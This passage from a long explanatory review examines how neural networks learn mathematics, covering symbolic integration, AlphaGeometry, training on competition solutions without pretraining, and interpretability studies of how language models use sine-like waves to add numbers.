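has the integral x² tan x + x. A model trained only on integrals that the program SymPy could find solved this problem, although SymPy could not. The model had thus gone beyond the program that supplied its answers. But it only needed to recognise tan²x + 1 as the slope of tan x, which is how SymPy itself writes that slope. It didn't need to know that tan²x + 1 equals 1/cos²x.

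Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the published model on much simpler functions. They used *a* sin(*bx*), *a* cos(*bx*) and *a* tan(*bx*), where *a* and *b* were random whole numbers up to 100. The integral of *a* cos(*bx*), for instance, is (*a*/*b*) sin(*bx*).

| Function | First answer wrong | All of 50 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a sin(bx) | 29.7% | 6.6% |
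| a cos(bx) | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| a tan(bx) | 24.2% | 13.9% |

The model integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it gave (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x). It changed the cosine to the right sine but got the division wrong. These results support Welleck and colleagues' conclusion that high test accuracy can hide a failure to apply a rule consistently. But the cosine errors they print are arithmetic mistakes, which suggests that the model had learned the trigonometric part of the rule better than the division.

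The model may have learned the form of the answer from nearly identical problems in training. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) raises the concern that test problems can match training problems in everything except their coefficients. A model could then recall the form and would only have to work out the numbers, which this model often got wrong.

Later researchers have mostly given such models a smaller role. In *AlphaIntegrator* (2024), a transformer chooses which integration step to try next. It explored 12.9 possibilities per solved problem on average, compared with 25.6 for SymPy. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reviewed 76 studies and found that most use machine learning to guide exact algorithms instead of replacing them, since even an excellent model sometimes gives wrong answers.

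### Laws that hold in wrong answers

Wrong answers can also show whether a model has learned a mathematical law. In *What is my math transformer doing?*, Charton (2022) tested this on matrices. A symmetric 5 × 5 matrix stretches five-dimensional space by five factors, called eigenvalues, along five perpendicular directions. Charton trained a transformer on examples alone to find these factors and directions. Each direction is a list of five numbers whose squares add up to 1.

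The model solved 92% of the test problems, but it found the factors to within 1% in 99.9% of cases, and its directions had almost exactly the right length in 98.9%. Most of its failures occurred because the directions weren't quite perpendicular. With 6 × 6 matrices, only 43% of the answers were right, but the factors were still correct in 99.6%. The model had evidently learned some laws of the subject better than others, and it followed those even when its answer as a whole was wrong.

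In two dimensions, a direction of length 1 has the form (cos θ, sin θ), so the law about lengths becomes cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The same test would work for a model that gives both the sine and the cosine of an angle. If its wrong answers still satisfied this identity, that would be evidence that it had learned how the two functions are related. The test wouldn't work for the transformer that Lee and colleagues trained, because that model learned sine but not cosine.

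Charton also found that the problems a model can solve depend on its training examples, as Lample and Charton had found for integrals. On the easier task of finding only the factors, a model trained on one common type of random matrix scored between 0% and 5% on matrices with only positive factors. A model trained on matrices with a wider spread of factors scored 100% on all seven types tested. For 8 × 8 matrices, at most 0.4% of the training examples with this wider spread had only positive factors, so Charton argues that the model wasn't just interpolating between memorised examples.

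### Proofs about triangles and circles

The best-known results on geometry come from AlphaGeometry, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for a proof about a figure, such as that two angles are equal. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a separate deduction engine. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the engine contains geometric and algebraic rules. It derives everything that follows from the facts it receives, but it can't add a new point to the figure.

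Many geometry proofs need a point that is not in the original figure. For example, suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint M of BC creates two triangles, ABM and ACM, whose sides have the same three lengths. The triangles are therefore identical in shape and size, so the angles at B and C are equal. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests such points and a deduction engine works out what follows from them. The two steps alternate until the engine reaches the conclusion.

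AlphaGeometry's language model learned from synthetic proofs rather than proofs written by people. Its designers generated figures by adding random points and had a deduction engine derive facts about them. They then traced each fact back to the smallest set of steps that proved it, which gave them a problem with a complete proof. According to Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million synthetic examples and solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems.

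This is a strong result for training on synthetic worked solutions. But the designers wrote the rules of geometry into the engine, and the engine also produced the proofs in the training data. The language model only had to learn where to add points, and even that contribution may be smaller than the score suggests. Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the 30 problems without any machine learning by combining a similar deduction engine with Wu's method, an older algebraic technique. They used a laptop and at most five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

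*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a successor with a faster engine, better synthetic data, a more general language for stating problems and a better language model. Another system, TongGeometry, solved all 30 problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports gold-medal-level results using heuristics to choose the extra points, so even that step may not require a language model.

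None of this tests whether a network can discover trigonometry from solved triangles. AlphaGeometry's proofs rely on relations between angles, ratios and distances, and the system doesn't have to calculate any sines. In a typical school exercise, a student knows two angles and a side and has to find another side. The standard solution uses the sine rule, a/sin A = b/sin B, where a and b are the sides opposite the angles A and B. Worked solutions would include this rule, so a model would have to discover it only if it were trained on bare answers.

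### Using trigonometry without knowing it

The networks that learn modular addition do discover some trigonometry, since they add numbers by means of the addition formulas for sines and cosines.

Yet the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed can't take a question about cos 60°. It accepts only the numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and it outputs only one of those numbers. Researchers can read cosines off its weights, but only for multiples of 360°/113. The closest of these to 60° is about 60.5°, whose cosine is 0.492 instead of 0.5. The network also can't apply the addition formulas to any task other than the one it trained on.

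The network therefore uses trigonometry but doesn't know it in the ordinary sense, which would include being able to answer a question about a cosine. In the same way, no one would say a slide rule knows that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, though it relies on this fact to multiply by adding lengths that stand for logarithms. Unlike the slide rule, which people designed, the network arrived at its method through training.

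A network can use trigonometry even more effectively if its designers build it in. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two neurons that calculate sines are enough to add any number of integers modulo p. A ReLU network needs more neurons as the list of integers gets longer. The sine network also worked well on lists longer than those in its training data. It had less to learn because its designers had already supplied the sine function.

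Conversely, the transformer that Lee and colleagues trained can give a value for sin 0.5, but there is no evidence that it uses any identity to find it. A better test would cover both values and identities. Researchers could train one network on both sines and cosines, withhold some angles, and check whether its answers for a + b agree with the addition formulas applied to its answers for a and b. If the network had learned only the shape of each curve, its answers would satisfy the formulas about as accurately as they matched the true values. Closer agreement, especially where the answers were wrong, would suggest that it had learned how sines and cosines are related.

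## Can a model learn school and competition mathematics with no earlier reading?

A school exam mixes arithmetic, algebra and word problems, so a model has to interpret each question before calculating. Researchers have trained models from scratch for such tests on answers without working, and on worked solutions written by either a computer program or other language models. Scores are highest where the answers show the most working, but long written solutions also contain the most mathematical explanation.

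### An E grade from bare answers

Saxton and colleagues gave their transformer 40 questions from public exams for British 16-year-olds, leaving out any with graphs, tables or figures. The model had 30 million weights and had trained only on computer-generated questions with final answers but no working. It got 14 right, roughly an E grade. It solved the simultaneous equations 5x + 2y = 11 and 4x − 3y = 18, but factorised y² − 10y + 16 as (y − 2)(y + 4) instead of (y − 2)(y − 8).

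That wrong answer has the right form and one correct factor, and other mistakes were similar. For the prime factors of 235,232,673, the model gave 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1,487, but the correct factors are 3, 13, 19 and 317,453. One trained transformer answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was missing. A general method of multiplication wouldn't depend on punctuation, though some sensitivity is unsurprising because the training questions hardly varied in wording.

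Some of the shortfall may come from having too few steps to calculate in before answering. Saxton and colleagues also trained an older type of network that reads one character at a time, and it did better when they gave it up to 16 blank steps before its answer. They thought a network might excel at unseen exams if its designers knew the syllabus and generated training data to match. Later work on competition mathematics comes close to that plan, but the answers in its training data include more than the final result.

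### Word problems with no definitions

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a network with about 100 million weights from scratch on generated word problems. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, in shuffled order. For example, one sentence might give the number of film studios at a school as the sum of two other quantities, and the question might ask how many backpacks the school has. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep it easy. A program wrote the solutions, which show one operation at a time and include only the calculations needed for the answer.

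Training on this data is a modest case of learning definitions from exercises alone, because no sentence in it explains a rule or defines a word. The network has to work out that a school daypack counts as a backpack and a dance studio as a classroom. There are 100 kinds of classroom, and a single problem mentions only a few, so the network can learn the category only by combining evidence from many problems.

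The researchers took more care than most to rule out memorisation. They reduced each solution to a template by removing its numbers and names, then used different templates for training and testing. The harder set of problems has at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for the network to store. On this set, the network trained on solutions with at most 21 operations, then solved 99.4% of new problems with 21 operations, 94.4% with 28, and 82.8% with 32. The problems that needed more operations contained about as much text as the training problems, so the network had to extend its reasoning, not just handle longer input.

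The researchers gave GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, five worked examples and an easier version of the problems, modulo 5. It got 11 of 30 right at 15 operations, little better than guessing. A small network trained only on problems of this kind, with at most 15 operations, solved 99.1% at that length, so training on a wide range of text was evidently no substitute for practice on this task.

The small network also planned its solutions. If a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y, the network calculates X and then Y, and skips E. The full version of the paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), tested this by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a property from a network's internal signals. At the end of the question, before the network had written anything, the probe identified which quantities the answer required with 99.6% accuracy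 for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for those with 32. Probes on an untrained network were much less accurate.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, but the network's mistakes suggest that it did use this plan. When the researchers replaced a problem's question with a different one, the network sometimes calculated unnecessary quantities. When the question came at the end of the problem, the probe had already marked between 51% and 83% of these quantities as necessary before the solution began, so many of the errors seem to start in the plan.

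The probes also showed that the network tracked which quantities depend on which others, even when the answer didn't require them. The researchers call this a skill beyond what the training data demands. The probes were about as accurate when the question came first, at roughly 98% or better, as when it came last, so the network doesn't seem to track everything just because it hasn't yet seen the question. Training on solved problems had therefore taught the network to represent these dependencies internally, with no text explaining how. However, the solutions did demonstrate the method, and the problems come from a single artificial family.

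### Competition problems from random weights

Competition mathematics is much less uniform. Hassid and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on worked solutions collected by Moshkov and colleagues, comparing random with pretrained starting weights. Each network trained on about 100 billion tokens. They also tried a short pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general web text, less than a thousandth of the amount used in full pretraining.

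They tested the networks on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school problems, and on four contests of 30 problems each. The scores are averages over ten attempts per problem.

| Weights | MATH-500, no pretraining | MATH-500, short | MATH-500, full | Contests, no pretraining | Contests, short | Contests, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.4% | 70.4% | 90.1% | 24.7% | 18.8% | 38.8% |
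| 3 billion | 74.8% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 24.9% | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| 7 billion | 79.5% | 88.0% | 93.6% | 27.1% | 39.2% | 47.9% |
| 14 billion | 79.2% | 88.0% | 92.5% | 29.0% | 42.2% | 44.8% |

The network with 7 billion weights trained on 3.2 million worked solutions, with no pretraining, and solved about four fifths of MATH-500. A network of the same size that was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, but not trained on the solutions, scored 4.2%. That low score was partly due to format, and it rose to 61.8% when the researchers accepted answers that didn't follow the instructions. On the contests, the pretrained network reached only 4.8% even with lenient marking. On these tests, then, training on the solutions alone led to higher scores than pretraining alone.

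Networks still did much worse without pretraining. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-weight network made about three times as many errors without pretraining as with it (20.5% against 6.4%). Increasing the size from 1.5 to 14 billion weights raised the contest score by only four points without pretraining, compared with 23 points with the short pretraining.

The short pretraining closed 84% of the gap on the contests at 14 billion weights, but at 1.5 billion it lowered the score on MATH-500 and on every contest. It also did harm when Hassid and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-weight networks on programming problems, so a few unlucky test questions can't be the reason. The mathematics and programming networks presumably started from the same briefly pretrained weights, and a poor start could explain both results.

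Moshkov and colleagues used a language model to remove training questions that closely resembled well-known tests, but such filters can miss some. The dates are better evidence that the networks had not seen the test problems, since the training collection appeared in April 2025 and one of the contests took place that November. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion network on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

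| Contest | No pretraining | Short pretraining | Full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.7% | 50.7% | 67.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.7% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 14.7% | 28.7% | 32.3% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 23.3% | 33.0% | 44.3% |

On the November contest, the network without pretraining solved about seven of the 30 problems per attempt, and it can't have memorised those solutions. Its drop in score from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 is more suggestive of memorisation, but the score of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote some of the training solutions, fell by a similar amount, from 79.1% to 64.3%. The 2025 problems may have been harder, although DeepSeek-R1 could also have trained on the 2024 ones.

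Hassid and colleagues print one complete solution by the 14-billion network without pretraining, for a problem from AIME 2025. It asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The network first converts the two numbers to b + 7 and 9b + 7. It then divides and finds that

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

so b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 must be greater than 16, which leaves 28 and 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70. The network checks both bases before giving its answer. All of this is in fluent English, which it had also learned only from the solutions.

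### A fitted distribution or a real skill

Hassid and colleagues interpret their results as evidence about how leading models improve. They argue that if training on worked solutions only unlocked abilities from pretraining, networks without pretraining should fail completely. Since these networks did well, they conclude that such training mainly fits a model to the particular kind of problem in the test.

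They also point to the lack of transfer. The mathematics networks failed at programming, and networks trained on programming solutions scored at most 0.1% on MATH-500. But the form of the answers may again explain the low scores. The fully pretrained 7-billion-parameter network also scored 0.1% after programming practice, although it had scored 61.8% under lenient marking before any practice. The practice probably taught it to answer everything with a program, which strict marking would reject, though it may instead have wiped out nearly all its mathematical ability.

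The opposing view is that the networks acquired a real skill limited to competition mathematics. The solution to the base problem supports this view, because each step follows from the one before and the network applies a general fact about remainders to numbers it has just derived. A student who had practised only contest problems might also be unable to write a program, but we would still say the student could do contest mathematics.

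These two views are partly compatible, because a skill can be both real and narrow. They differ on whether a network can combine familiar steps in a way it has never seen, or needs a training solution that combines them in nearly the same way. Even the November contest doesn't settle this, because new contest problems often resemble old ones.

A better test would withhold combinations of topics. Researchers could remove every training problem that involves both number bases and divisibility, keep those that involve only one, and retrain the network. If it could still solve the removed problems, it would have a skill that goes beyond the solution paths in its training data. If it failed on them but did well on each topic separately, the narrower reading would be right. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test with word problems, keeping the solution templates used in training separate from those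 used in testing, and their network passed.

Another version needs no new training. Researchers have the full list of 540,000 training problems, so they could rank the test problems by how closely each resembles its nearest match in the list. If the network relied on close matches, its accuracy would fall steeply as the resemblance weakened. Unusual problems may also be harder, so researchers could compare the results with those of the fully pretrained network.

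### The solutions came from models that had read mathematics

A more basic objection to saying that these networks learned without reading is that the models that wrote their training solutions had already trained on mathematical text. Textbook content can reach the networks through those solutions. In its solution to the base problem, for example, the network explains early on that 17 in base b equals 1 × b + 7, which is the definition of the notation applied to one number. The network could hardly have produced this sentence unless its training solutions contained many like it.

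The objection is stronger because both the reasoning and the answer came from language models for about two thirds of the problems in the collection. Moshkov and colleagues found final answers in the forum discussions for only 190,000 of the 540,000 problems, and used the models' most common answer for the rest.

Another model then added more explanation. Solutions from models like DeepSeek-R1 consist of a long stretch of thinking followed by a summary, and some of these summaries gave only the final answer. Moshkov and colleagues wanted fuller summaries for training models to choose between competing solutions, so they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write four new summaries for each solution and kept the longest one that reached the same answer. The network's solution to the base problem ends with such a summary, in seven numbered steps that read much like a worked example in a textbook.

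So the training data contained mathematical text, and the experiment doesn't show that a network could work out the same mathematics from problems and answers alone. The networks also didn't learn everything their teachers could do. Without pretraining, the 14-billion-parameter network scored 30.3% on AIME 2025, less than half the score of either DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B.

Hassid and colleagues didn't include the obvious control, which is to train the same networks on the same problems with only the final answers. Those networks would probably do far worse, because small models learn multiplication badly without written steps. If they did nearly as well, the explanations in the solutions would matter much less than they appear to.

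This objection mostly doesn't apply to the word problems of Ye and colleagues, because a program wrote the solutions. A solution might contain "B = p + W = 17 + 13 = 7", which is correct modulo 23, but the solutions don't explain what a sum is or why one quantity depends on another. These results are therefore better evidence that a model can learn without domain text, although the mathematics is much simpler.

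### Documents turned into questions and answers

Models trained on rewritten documents help to separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from the effect of what the answers contain.

Patel and colleagues compared networks with 1.8 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens, either from ordinary web documents or from question–answer pairs made from those documents. After 300 billion tokens, the network trained on pairs scored 33% on MixEval, a mixture of general tests, while the one trained on documents scored 24%.

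Training on question-answer pairs did almost nothing for mathematics. On the mathematical questions in MixEval, the network trained on pairs scored 1.3% on 40 school word problems from GSM8K and got none of 31 competition problems right. The network trained on ordinary documents scored zero on both, so converting the documents into pairs did not cause the low scores. These samples are small, but the 1.5-billion-parameter network of Hassid and colleagues scored 74.4% on MATH-500, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

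The number of mathematical examples doesn't explain the difference. Patel and colleagues generated more than a billion questions, and about 0.58% of them, some six million, concern mathematics. That is nearly twice the 3.2 million competition solutions. But the answers to these questions are mostly excerpts from web pages, which may describe a topic without solving anything, whereas every competition solution works through a problem to its end. Mathematics also made up a far larger share of the competition networks' training, since they trained on nothing else. Either difference could matter, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

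*SYNTH* (2025) describes a dataset that includes more reasoning, and includes it with every answer. Its designers started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles and used language models to turn them into problems with written reasoning. For arithmetic, they took about 3,000 formalised exercises and varied the numbers. The models that wrote the reasoning were given information that the trained network would not have, such as the final answer to an exercise, but had to write as if they were still working it out.

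The designers trained two small networks on less than 200 billion tokens of this data. They report that the larger one, Baguettotron, with 321 million weights, had the best results in its size class on several tests, including GSM8K. Even the smaller one, Monad, with 56 million weights, did better than chance. Both are much smaller than the networks of Patel and colleagues, so size probably doesn't explain why those networks scored near zero on school problems. Reasoning in the answers more likely explains the difference, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

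It is harder to tell what kind of mathematics these small networks learned. A network could store the solution patterns of 3,000 exercises and only fill in new numbers. It could not have done this with the word problems of Ye and colleagues, which have 90 trillion templates. Training on *SYNTH* is also very different from training without domain text, because its designers chose the Wikipedia articles so that the network would learn what they explain.

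## What does ordinary text add?

Pretraining on ordinary text usually makes mathematics easier to learn. It nearly halved the number of examples one model needed to learn about zero, and even brief pretraining closed most of the gap on competition problems for Hassid and colleagues' largest network. Experiments on plain addition show more precisely what a network learns from text, because researchers can train the same network with and without pretraining and compare how the two versions represent numbers.

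### Sums with and without pretraining

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." The numbers went up to 260, each number and answer was a single token, and 80% of the pairs were used for training. The model got 99.74% of held-out sums right when it started from pretrained weights, but 94.44% when it started from random weights. The version that started from random weights made about 21 times as many errors, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

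The gap was larger for GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights and reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch. The researchers then gave the untrained network the pretrained model's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token. They kept these fixed and started all the other weights at random. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs. This network therefore got a good way of representing numbers from the text and learned how to add from the sums.

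### How waves give the size and the last digit

The pretrained model scores candidate answers with waves, as the modular networks do. A wave's period is the distance after which it repeats, so a low frequency means a long period. The strongest short-period waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The table shows how waves of different periods would score three candidates for 15 + 93 if each wave had height 1 and peaked at the right answer, 108.

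| Period | Score for 108 | Score for 109 | Score for 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Together, the long and short waves can single out 108. The long wave gives higher scores to numbers of about the right size but barely separates 108 from 109. The short waves separate those two easily but give 118 the same score as 108, because both end in 8.

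Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing the low or high frequencies from different parts of the fine-tuned model.

| Removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High frequencies | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The model trained from scratch had no strong high frequencies, which explains why it often missed by one.

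Zhou and colleagues also found that all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on these sums were multiples of 10, and suggested that those models use the same mechanism. The errors are weak evidence for this, since someone who forgets to carry also makes an error of 10.

### Why modular networks find the waves unaided

The small networks that learned modular addition had no pretraining either, yet they found several frequencies. The task seems to explain the difference. Modulo 113, the number after 112 is 0, so a network that places numbers on a line in order of size will be wrong whenever a sum wraps around. In ordinary addition, a network can get nearly the right answer using a line, and nothing in the task forces it to use circles.

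Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested this explanation by training transformers of about 300 million weights from scratch on two kinds of sum. In the first, all the numbers and answers were below 1,000 and took one token each, so the sums could be read as ordinary addition, addition modulo 1000 or addition modulo 1111. The outcome depended on the run. With the usual training method, one network showed grokking and another never generalised, and a simple classifier could not read the last digit of a number from any of the networks' embeddings.

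The other kind used numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. To add 2,700 and 5,800, a network must produce 500 as the last token, which is 700 + 800 modulo 1000. Long sums therefore contain modular addition, and every network trained on them learned embeddings that let the classifier predict the last digit almost perfectly. So training on sums that span several tokens can produce these features without pretraining on text. The contrast that Zhou and colleagues found holds for numbers that fit into a single token.

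The periods come from how we write the numbers. When Fu and colleagues used base 15, the networks learned periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16 they learned no useful periods. The researchers' explanation is that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so a network can split each digit's sum into two smaller problems, but 16 has no such split. That can't be the whole explanation, because 113 doesn't split either, and networks still learn waves for addition modulo 113. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts for modular addition.

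### Where the number embeddings come from

Fu and colleagues found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every text-trained model they examined, including word embeddings from before the transformer. They found the same waves in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write 50 and 100 more often than 49 and 101. A strong wave can therefore result solely from how often people write round numbers.

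To be useful for addition, embeddings should also group numbers by last digit. A wave doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model places each number on a line at

5 × (last digit) + B × (number of tens).

If B is 0.03, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38, apart from those that end in 6 or 8. If B is 31, 17 lies at 66 and 27 at 97, and numbers such as 21 (at 67) and 18 (at 71) fall between them, so the endings are mixed. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases. Something similar happened in an LSTM, an older type of network, whose embeddings had stronger waves than a transformer's but did not reveal the last digit.

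This is a good reason to distrust studies that only look for waves. It is a weaker reason to distrust the work of Zhou and colleagues or Nanda and colleagues, who also removed the waves and saw performance collapse.

To find out what in the text leads the model to group numbers, Fu and colleagues pretrained the same transformer on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, restricting the text in different ways. They then measured how well a classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

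| Restriction | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens visible at a time | 72.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Two tokens visible at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The waves remained after every one of these changes. The grouping needed context from both the words around a number and other numbers nearby. The researchers don't identify which kinds of sentence matter most, so it is unclear whether written calculations contribute more than, say, dates and prices.

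*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that simple word embeddings take the form of sines and cosines if how often two words occur together depends only on how far apart they are on a cycle. This might be roughly true of months. Patterns of word use can therefore produce a circle in the embeddings even if no sentence describes the cycle.

The grouping is associated with faster learning. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on sums of six and nine digits, the one pretrained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one pretrained on text with random numbers. The random numbers also removed everything else that text conveys about numbers, so the grouping may not explain all of the difference.

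Larger models represent properties of numbers that aren't directly visible in the way they are written. The last digit shows whether a number is even, but not its remainder modulo 7. Llama-3-8B was at chance for modulo 7, while DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, scored 84 on the same scale.

### Three accounts of one sum

Researchers who have examined several text-trained models give different accounts of how the models use these representations. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 is a convenient example for comparing these accounts.

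Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that these models represent a number a by a itself together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This representation is called a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into one for the sum, as in the Clock algorithm.

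| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Angle of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

The totals match the angles of 95 once full turns are subtracted. The number 195 has the same four angles, so only the straight part of the helix can distinguish it from 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a different sum and replaced its internal signal for the first number with the helix formula's approximation of the signal for the original number. This raised the original answer's score 86% as much as inserting the true signal did. A polynomial with the same number of terms reached 37%. In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs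 turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and their evidence for Llama3.1-8B was weaker.

Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics" in which each neuron responds to its own pattern and there is no single procedure of this kind. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the arithmetic. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the questions it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Much of the accuracy remained because other heuristics also supported the right answer.

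The same researchers followed Pythia-6.9B through its pretraining and found that the heuristics built up gradually. They saw no sign that these had replaced an earlier method. Llama3-8B had more relevant neurons on average for questions it got wrong than for those it got right, but they contributed less to the right answer. Some neurons also failed to respond to questions that fitted their pattern, which would not happen with a reliable algorithm.

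In 2025, Anthropic used a more readable approximation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. The trace showed two parallel paths. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 makes about 92. The other uses something like a memorised table of single-digit sums, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

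This method doesn't need a separate carrying step, but its estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer. Otherwise, the result is wrong by a multiple of 10. Most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off in this way. According to Subhash Kantamneni's blog post on the helix work, 45.7% of them were too small by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too large by exactly 10.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one case, the model had to predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, so adding the volume number to it gave a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model evidently used the same arithmetic for citations as for sums.

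### How far the accounts agree

The heuristics and helix accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is active at every tenth number, so its activity is a wave of period 10. A neuron that responds to answers between 90 and 100 carries information about size, as do the long waves and the straight part of the helix. Many of the heuristics could therefore describe single neurons that read a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

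*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write to waves of different periods. In the post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports that such neurons in layer 18 fall into groups, each of which adds numbers modulo one period. For 6 + 8, separate groups compute the answer modulo 2, 5 and 10, giving 0, 4 and 4.

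The model uses the same neurons for questions about the calendar. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A network trained only on a table of months would not need this detour, since small networks can do modular addition directly. Llama apparently reuses the decimal addition it learned from text. Goodfire tested this mechanism by changing the positions on the circles, which changed the model's answer. But the interventions were many times larger than the model's normal signals, and Goodfire calls its account incomplete. Fine-tuning seems to build on the same circles, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning sharpened waves already present in this model.

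In GPT-2-XL, attention supplied most of the information about the last digit, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs did most of the addition. The models may really differ, or the discrepancy may come from fine-tuning, because GPT-2-XL was fine-tuned and the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, including GPT-J, were not.

A table of single-digit sums and the Clock algorithm are also different ways to find a last digit. Damaging one table entry should affect only sums of numbers ending in that entry's two digits, while damaging a wave should affect sums with many different endings. Researchers could run both tests on one model, but so far they have mostly studied different models, which may add in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark think a model may combine several algorithms.

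Whether such a mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. It works on sums that the model hasn't seen, so it is more than a list of answers. But it depends on many approximate parts. Unlike the school method, it also doesn't extend naturally to numbers of any length, because an estimate would have to stay within 5 of the answer however large the numbers became.

### Documents that show a method

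Text also demonstrates how to solve problems. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text. For each question, it estimated how much each document had influenced the model's response.

On factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. On simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same document tended to influence many problems of the same type. Many of these documents showed a procedure, such as a formula for the slope or code that calculates it.

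The researchers conclude that the models combine methods from different documents instead of looking up answers. But the influence scores are estimates, and the sample was a small part of the pretraining text, so documents outside it might have contained the answers. Still, lookup alone does not easily explain why one document should help with so many different numbers.

A document that works through a slope calculation is much like a worked solution in a set of exercises. Ordinary text may therefore help partly for the same reason worked solutions do, although such examples are spread thinly over a huge number of pages. This would help explain why networks trained only on worked solutions can do well at competition mathematics, and why bare answers are a poorer substitute for ordinary text.

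### Stating the rule

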